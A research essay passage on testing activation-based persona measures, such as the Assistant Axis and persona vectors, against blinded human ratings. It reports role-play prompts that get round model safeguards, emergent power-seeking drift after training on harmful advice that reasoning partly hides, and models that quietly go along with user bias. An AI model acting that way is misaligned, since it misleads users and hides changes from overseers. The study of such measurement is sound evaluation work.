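While a persona vector measures one trait, Lu and colleagues looked for directions in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) that separate whole characters. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies per role. An automated judge removed the replies in which the model hadn't adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest to make the role vectors.

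They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Four to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The first direction was much the same in all three models, and ran from roles such as reviewer and consultant to characters such as a bard or a ghost. The models' ordinary replies lay very close to the consultant end.

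Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles. Again, the main direction separated traits expected of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) from traits developers would discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter). These results depend partly on which roles and traits were on the lists. A list with more office jobs and fewer roles such as "ghost" might have produced a different main direction.

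To get a measure that doesn't depend on how the analysis turns out in each model, they defined the Assistant Axis as a simple difference:

$$v_{\text{Assistant}} = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of the vectors for roles it fully adopted. At the middle layer of every model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction.

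A model's position on the axis partly predicted whether it would give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had the models play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked a harmful one. They used 2,750 such openings and 440 harmful questions. The farther the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing an angel, though both were about as far from the Assistant end.

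In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed them to discuss their own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but the change from its previous reply poorly (0.10). This is another reason to ask the same question early and late in a conversation.

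Steering gave causal evidence for the axis. When a system prompt told Qwen3 32B that it was a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get around their safeguards.

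The axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, but not what that character is. If an update turned the blunt adviser into a cheerful assistant, the new version's ordinary replies would still lie at the Assistant end of its own axis, because that axis would be based on the new default. To detect the change, researchers would need to use vectors for the adviser's own traits or measure both versions along version 1's axis.

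Applying one version's vector to another only makes sense if their activations are comparable. This is plausible when one version was made by further training the other. In Gemma 2 27B, role vectors from the chat model and the pretrained model it was built from had cosine similarities above 0.99, although both sets were computed from the chat model's replies. Training can also change the typical size of activations, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled their steering to the size of each model's activations. Two models that a company trained separately may not even produce the same number of activations per token, and each would need its own vector.

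### Which models outsiders can measure

Outsiders can calculate these measures only for models whose weights are public. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let users prompt their closed models and read the replies, but don't share the activations. Researchers outside OpenAI could therefore compare blinded ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-5, but not their persona vectors. Karny and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because they needed access to its activations. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was a frontier model or had reasoning training, so it is uncertain how well the Assistant Axis describes the products most people use.

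Running a closed model's replies through an open model does not get around this limit. If researchers gave Claude's replies to Llama and projected Llama's activations onto a bluntness vector, the scores would show how Llama processes Claude's text. This might be useful as an automated judge, but it would not measure Claude's internals. Only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can compare the model's internal scores with what raters perceive.

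## Testing internal measures against ratings, and reading their disagreements

A vector that steers a model well may still be a poor measure of what people notice in its replies. Researchers with access to the model's activations can check this by comparing the vector's scores with blinded ratings of the same replies. Before anyone uses a bluntness vector in a behavioural map, its scores should predict bluntness ratings on tasks not used to build it, and predict them better than length and formatting do. The scores should also correlate more strongly with bluntness ratings than with ratings of other traits. If researchers steer the model with the vector at different strengths, blinded raters should rank the replies as blunter when the steering is stronger.

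### Predicting ratings in new tasks

Researchers fix the vector, the layer and the scoring formula using development replies, then score replies from held-out tasks that people have already rated. Suppose the scores correlate with rated bluntness at 0.6 for advice, the task that supplied the development replies, but at 0.1 for trip planning, a held-out task. Researchers then shouldn't use the scores to fill any cells for trip planning.

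Karny and colleagues came close to such a test. They had 246 people chat with Llama 3.1 8B for ten minutes and then rate it on six traits. In the first session, participants saw no internal scores, and their ratings differed from the model's average scores by about 0.64 for a helpful assistant and 0.69 for a role-playing chatbot, on a scale from −1 to 1. The predictions they made before chatting, after reading only the system prompt, were closer to the model's starting scores (0.57 and 0.63).

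Karny and colleagues treat the internal scores as the reference and conclude that people misjudged the model. But the same numbers could mean that the scores describe the replies badly. The researchers had checked the scores against the trait levels specified in system prompts, not against ratings of replies. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which describes an earlier display of this kind, used the same sort of check. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because a person who rated every trait 0.6 higher than its score would have an error of 0.6 but would still agree exactly with the scores about which traits were strongest.

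One participant gave the chatbot the maximum rating for empathy, although its score on the empathy vector was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error but acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. If fifty blinded raters also found the replies warm, the vector scores would be wrong as a measure of perceived empathy, whatever else they measured.

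Another participant's rating supports the vector. This person saw only a fixed display, which showed slight empathy (0.08), but found the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated it −0.7. The current score, which the display didn't show, averaged −0.51 over nine later turns. But the conversation had moved to personal finance, and the researchers took each score at the end of the user's message, so the low scores may reflect the dryness of the user's questions rather than any coldness in the model's answers.

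### Beyond length and formatting

An internal score might predict ratings only because it tracks the length of replies. To check, researchers can predict the ratings from word counts, headings, lists and bold type, then add the internal score and see how much the prediction improves. Suppose these surface features explain 30% of the variation in bluntness ratings of held-out replies. If adding the score raises this to 42%, the score contains information that the surface features lack. A rise to only 31% would mean that the surface features predict the ratings almost as well without it. This comparison may slightly understate the score's value, because brevity may be part of the adviser's bluntness, so researchers should also report how well the score predicts ratings by itself.

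Researchers can also vary style deliberately. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) combines personalities, roles and styles in 54 conditions. Two automated judges scored the dialogues, and the paper warns that their agreement does not establish how people would perceive the same text. Researchers could ask the adviser for long blunt replies and short gentle ones. If the vector gives the short gentle replies higher scores, it mostly measures brevity.

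### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A bluntness vector's scores should correlate strongly with human ratings of bluntness and less strongly with ratings of other traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed checking both at once by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. The invented example below has two traits and two methods.

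| | People: bluntness | People: thrift | Vector: bluntness | Vector: thrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: bluntness | (0.85) | | | |
| People: thrift | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Vector: bluntness | 0.50 | 0.28 | (0.70) | |
| Vector: thrift | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.70) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The correlations of 0.50 and 0.35 compare human ratings and vectors on the same trait, where high values are evidence of convergent validity. Correlations between different traits should be lower, and finding that they are is evidence of discriminant validity.

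The bluntness vector matches the ratings fairly well, correlating 0.50 with rated bluntness and only 0.28 with rated thrift. The thrift vector matches them badly, correlating more with rated bluntness (0.45) than with rated thrift (0.35). The two vectors also correlate 0.65 with each other, although people's ratings of the two traits correlate only 0.30, so something about the method must be raising the correlation between the vectors. Perhaps the instructions for both traits produced short replies, and both vectors partly represent brevity. The researchers should rebuild them from pairs of replies with similar lengths, and include thrifty advice that is gentle.

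People's ratings can share a method too. If the same person rates both traits, a halo effect may account for part of the 0.30, so it is better to have different people rate the two traits.

A table of this kind is informative only if the methods really differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes a table comparing the models' self-reports on the paper's five traits with their scores on a Big Five inventory. The models answered both questionnaires themselves, so a habit of choosing one end of the scale could affect every correlation.

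Low correlations everywhere are no better. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two programs scored users on the same traits from text, and their scores for each trait correlated only 0.06 on average. Correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper takes this as a sign that neither program confuses one trait with another, but the evidence is weak because the programs didn't agree about any trait.

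### How unreliability lowers a correlation

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the ratings and the vector, researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without that error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}} = \frac{0.50}{\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.70}} \approx 0.65$$

So the observed correlation of 0.50 for bluntness understates how closely the vector and the ratings agree about the underlying trait. After the correction, the thrift vector still correlates more strongly with rated bluntness (0.58) than with rated thrift (0.47). The correction also raises the correlation between the two vectors from 0.65 to 0.93, so apart from random error they measure nearly the same thing.

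The correction raises the estimate and widens its margin of error. With 100 independent replies, the 95% interval around 0.50 runs from 0.34 to 0.63. After correction it runs from 0.44 to 0.82, even if the researchers know both reliabilities exactly. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If long replies lower both the ratings and the vector's scores, the correction will exaggerate an agreement that is partly due to length.

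Researchers should report both figures because they have different uses. The corrected 0.65 describes how similar the underlying qualities are. Anyone who wants to replace a rating with a score from this vector has to rely on the 0.50, because that score includes noise.

### Putting steered replies in order

Steering gives researchers replies whose order they know in advance, at least if the vector works. *PERSONA* tested vectors for both ends of each Big Five dimension at four strengths, where 0 is the unsteered model. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100. Four of the ten traits show how different the results can be:

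| Trait | Strength −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Careless | 1 | 3 | 84 | 96 |
| Calm | 55 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The score for outgoing rises at every step, while the score for careless hardly changes and then jumps. The model is already so calm that steering it further toward calm has no visible effect, so if raters had been unable to order those replies, that would not have shown that the vector was wrong. The scores for calm and dependable don't rise quite steadily, although the paper says that scores do so for every vector.

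The paper also reports a human check of 200 replies, covering five questions for each of the ten traits at all four steering strengths. Three experts scored the replies from 1 to 5 without seeing the strength or one another's scores. The correlation between GPT-4.1-mini's scores and the experts' mean scores averaged 0.91 across traits and was at least 0.88 for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average correlation was also 0.91.

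This is good evidence that the automated judges were not inventing the differences, but each trait had only 20 replies. If those were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.91 would run from about 0.78 to 0.96. Replies at very different strengths are also easy to tell apart, which makes a high correlation easier to get. And the check tests the judges, not the vectors. The paper averages the experts' scores over all four strengths, so it doesn't show whether people saw the trait increase from one strength to the next. The same 200 sets of scores could answer that if the researchers published them by strength. (The paper's ethics statement says its evaluations involved no human subjects, which is hard to square with the three experts.)

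*PERSONA* also tested whether steering one trait affects another. With steering towards outgoingness held constant, moving the compassion setting from −1 to 2 raised agreeableness from 85 to 98 but extraversion only from 84 to 86. The difference is clear, but the test covers only one pair of traits, and GPT-4.1-mini gave both scores. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classifies how each of 53 traits responds to steering and what happens when two are steered together. Blinded raters couldn't cover that many combinations, but they could check the traits that matter to a particular character.

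For the adviser, each rater could read three replies to one prompt, steered at strengths 0, 1 and 2, and rank them by bluntness. A rater who guessed would get the order right one time in six. Other raters would rank the same replies for warmth or thrift. Another set of replies would use a random vector of the same length. Raters should also mark replies that don't make sense, so researchers can tell whether the order reflects the trait or the damage from strong steering.

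### Kaplan's reasoning experiment

In an October 2026 experiment by Kaplan, an internal measure disagreed with a model's answers. Kaplan trained every copy of Qwen3.5-9B in the drift study on the same 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The results below are for the self-interest questions, which are about declining unneeded resources, and compare each copy with the one trained only on correct advice.

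Kaplan took the internal readings with published code, measuring how far the copies had moved along directions for seven traits. The table shows the readings for power-seeking, the trait that most closely matches the self-interest questions. Each reading is a percentage of the shift in the copy trained entirely on harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | Internal power-seeking reading |
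|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

At 75% harmful advice, the internal reading and the answers with reasoning off had both already moved most of the way. The copy also gave harmful medical advice more often with reasoning off. An automated classifier labelled 42% of its answers to new medical questions as harmful, compared with 2% when reasoning was on.

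Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run, the fall at 75% was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens, although Kaplan usually had to cut the model off before it finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence, the fall was about 15 points, compared with 23 when nothing came before the answer. Merely having a reasoning phase might help, but the difference was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

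The model did not seem to be hiding bad intentions behind good answers. The classifier labeled the 75% copy's reasoning as aligned about 95% of the time, similar to the rate for its answers. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's earlier safety training take effect. Training a copy on the same answers with reasoning included would help separate these explanations, because only the first predicts that the change would then appear when the model reasons.

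A ceiling effect explains part of the result. With reasoning on, even the copy trained on correct advice gave the aligned answer 97% of the time, so small differences were hard to detect, though a fall of 30 points would still have been obvious.

### What the internal readings measured

Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning switched off, so they naturally resemble the answers given with reasoning off. They don't show the model's activations after reasoning, so the experiment doesn't establish that the internal measure was right and the answers were misleading. If a new reading, taken after reasoning at the start of the final answer, were back at its usual level, reasoning would have changed the model's internal state as well as its words. If the reading stayed high while the answers looked normal, the disagreement would be much more worrying.

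The readings also changed with ordinary training. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice the further shift that harmful advice added, although the copy trained on correct advice did not give more self-interested answers. Without that copy for comparison, a researcher would have mistaken a side effect of training for a dangerous change in character. Repeating the training with a different random seed changed the reading by 16% of the full shift, so the 71% figure is imprecise.

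Kaplan also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, and writes that its behaviour and internal reading agreed. Both moved, but not equally. At 75% harmful advice, the internal reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while aligned answers had fallen by 18.6 points, about 61% of their fall at 100%.

Nobody has yet shown that people would notice the changes in either model. An automated classifier scored the answers, and a human checked very few of them. Kaplan labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled all 60 in the sample, without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier agreed with these labels 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position.

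Blinded ratings are the natural next test, and Kaplan has kept the replies and will share the text of most of them with other researchers on request. Raters could see two answers to the same question, one from the correct-advice copy and one from the 75% copy, and choose the more self-interested. A rater who agreed with every classifier label, and guessed when both answers had the same label, would pick the 75% copy's answer in about 65% of pairs with reasoning off and 51% with reasoning on. If people picked it in 55% of the reasoning-on pairs, they would be noticing something the classifier missed. Detecting a difference that small would take about 780 independent judgements. Raters should also judge answers to real users' prompts, because two automated judges rated Kaplan's questions as looking very much like tests.

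### When an update changes one measure or both

Suppose a company updates the blunt adviser, and researchers compare ratings and internal scores for the two versions. If both show less bluntness, the simplest explanation is that the adviser has become gentler, but longer replies could produce the same result if length affects both measures. To check, the researchers can compare replies of similar length. They can then use the bluntness vector to steer the new version towards bluntness and see whether the ratings return to their earlier level. If they do, the vector can reverse the change that people noticed, but the update may not have worked by shifting the model along the same direction.

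If neither measure changes, the character may have survived, but the study may also have been too small or used tasks in which the character rarely appears. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a change large enough to matter, and testing a version of the model deliberately made gentler shows whether the measures could have detected a change. Both measures may also miss the trait that changed. A bluntness score would not have detected the goblins that appeared in replies from OpenAI's models, so some raters should read many replies and describe anything that strikes them.

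If only the internal score changes, as in Kaplan's reasoning-on tests, there are at least three possibilities:

- The model has a tendency that these prompts or settings don't bring out. Researchers should collect ratings with reasoning off, in longer conversations and in other tasks.
- Training has moved the score without affecting the trait. They should train a matched control without the suspect data and see whether its score moves as far.
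- The vector no longer represents the same thing in the new version. They should build it again from version 2's own replies and compare the results.

It would be a mistake to report the internal change as a hidden loss of character before trying these, or to dismiss it because raters noticed no change in one setting.

If only the ratings change, the researchers can first use anchor replies to check whether the raters have become stricter, and normalised copies to check whether they are reacting to formatting. If neither explains the change, the vector has probably missed something. For example, version 2 might be less blunt because it now leaves its verdict to the last paragraph, even though each sentence is as direct as before. An average over all the tokens could hardly register that. The researchers can try other token positions and layers on development replies, then test whatever works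 best on new ones.

### Using each measure to improve the other

Ratings can reveal where an internal measure goes wrong. Researchers fit a line that converts the vector's scores into predicted ratings, then look at the errors task by task. Suppose the predicted bluntness of the adviser's code replies averages 5.8 but people rate them 4.6, while the predictions for advice are right. Terse code probably raises the vector's score even when the reply isn't blunt. Subtracting 1.2 from the predictions for code would correct the average, but it would not make the vector better at distinguishing blunt code replies from gentle ones. A better fix is to build a new vector from rated code replies and check it with different raters and prompts.

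Researchers can also use an internal measure to choose what raters read. Scoring 10,000 prompts takes little work compared with having people read the replies. Researchers could score both versions of the adviser on all 10,000, find the contexts where the scores differ most, and send those to raters. Kaplan's work followed roughly this order, since the full set of tests with reasoning off came after the internal readings had changed and the answers given with reasoning on had not.

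When prompts are chosen for their extreme scores, those scores are partly due to luck, so raters should judge fresh replies to these prompts. They should also judge replies to a random sample of prompts. Without that sample, the researchers would know that bluntness had fallen in the worst cases but not how often users would meet such cases. Raters may also find changes in the random sample that the vector cannot detect.

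### Surface style and inherited labels

Defenders of internal measures object that raters see only the behaviour researchers sampled, and that a pleasing style can mislead them. Karny and colleagues give the example of a model that decides to go along with a user's bias without making this obvious in its reply. Sun and Zhang found a related problem with an automated judge, and human raters could also be taken in by warm language. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and chose how much to pay back, strong steering tripled the judge's altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half.

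This objection is strong when the claim is about what a model would do, but weak when it is about recognisability, because people's judgements define what is recognisable. Researchers can also reduce the problem by giving the model decisions with visible consequences, as Sun and Zhang did, and showing raters both the decision and the explanation.

Internal measures have a similar problem, because a vector inherits any mistakes in the labels used to build it. If the labels don't distinguish rudeness from bluntness, the vector can still steer the model, so a steering test won't reveal the mistake.

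Using human labels to build the vector would help, provided that the ratings used to test it come from different people. If the same people supplied both, the vector could reproduce their misunderstandings and still do well on the test because it matched their ratings.

### A joint model with error in both measures

Researchers can also analyse the two measures together, without treating either as perfect. Suppose $\theta_i$ is the true bluntness of reply $i$, and $L_i$ is its length. Rater $r$ gives it a rating $X_{ir}$, and the vector gives it a score $Y_i$:

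$$X_{ir} = a_X + \lambda_X\theta_i + \gamma_X L_i + R_r + e_{ir}$$

$$Y_i = a_Y + \lambda_Y\theta_i + \gamma_Y L_i + u_i$$

The $\lambda$ terms show how strongly each measure follows bluntness, and the $\gamma$ terms show how strongly it follows length. $R_r$ is the rater's severity, $e_{ir}$ is the remaining error in the rating, and $u_i$ is the error in the internal score. The $a$ terms only set each scale's starting point. Formatting and other surface features can have their own terms.

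Two measures are not enough to estimate all this, because a correlation of 0.50 could come from good ratings and a poor vector or the reverse. Repeated ratings show how much raters disagree, but not whether they share a mistake. A third measure helps. If ratings, vector and automated judge have unrelated errors, and length is left aside, the correlation between any two is the product of how well each one follows the trait. For the ratings,

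$$\lambda_{\text{ratings}}^2 = \frac{r_{\text{ratings, vector}} \times r_{\text{ratings, judge}}}{r_{\text{vector, judge}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the ratings correlate 0.50 with the vector and 0.60 with the judge, and the vector and judge correlate 0.45 with each other. The ratings then correlate 0.82 with the trait, the judge 0.73 and the vector 0.61.

Now suppose the same judge chose the replies used to build the vector, and mistakes shared by the judge and the vector raise their correlation from 0.45 to 0.60. The formula then gives 0.71 for the ratings, 0.85 for the judge and 0.71 for the vector. The shared mistakes make both automated measures look better and the ratings look worse, although the ratings haven't changed. A joint model therefore needs either a judge that had no part in building the vector or an extra term for the errors the two share.

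The meaning of $\theta$ also depends on the claim. If researchers want to know how blunt people find the adviser, an effect of length on the ratings is part of the answer and they shouldn't remove it. If they want to know whether the adviser tells users unwelcome truths, the effect of length is a bias, and they need evidence besides ratings of tone, such as whether the model advised against a bad plan.

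One value of $\theta$ for each version would not fit Kaplan's results, because the same copy behaved so differently with reasoning on and off. The statistical model should estimate the trait separately in each context and then measure how closely the contexts agree. This takes a lot of data, and complicated models like this often fail to produce a stable solution. A simpler start is Marsh and colleagues' extension of Campbell and Fiske's method, which applies the original comparisons to correlations that a measurement model has already corrected for error. For the adviser, researchers could begin with two traits, two contexts and three measures, and add more only if the simple version predicts new ratings.
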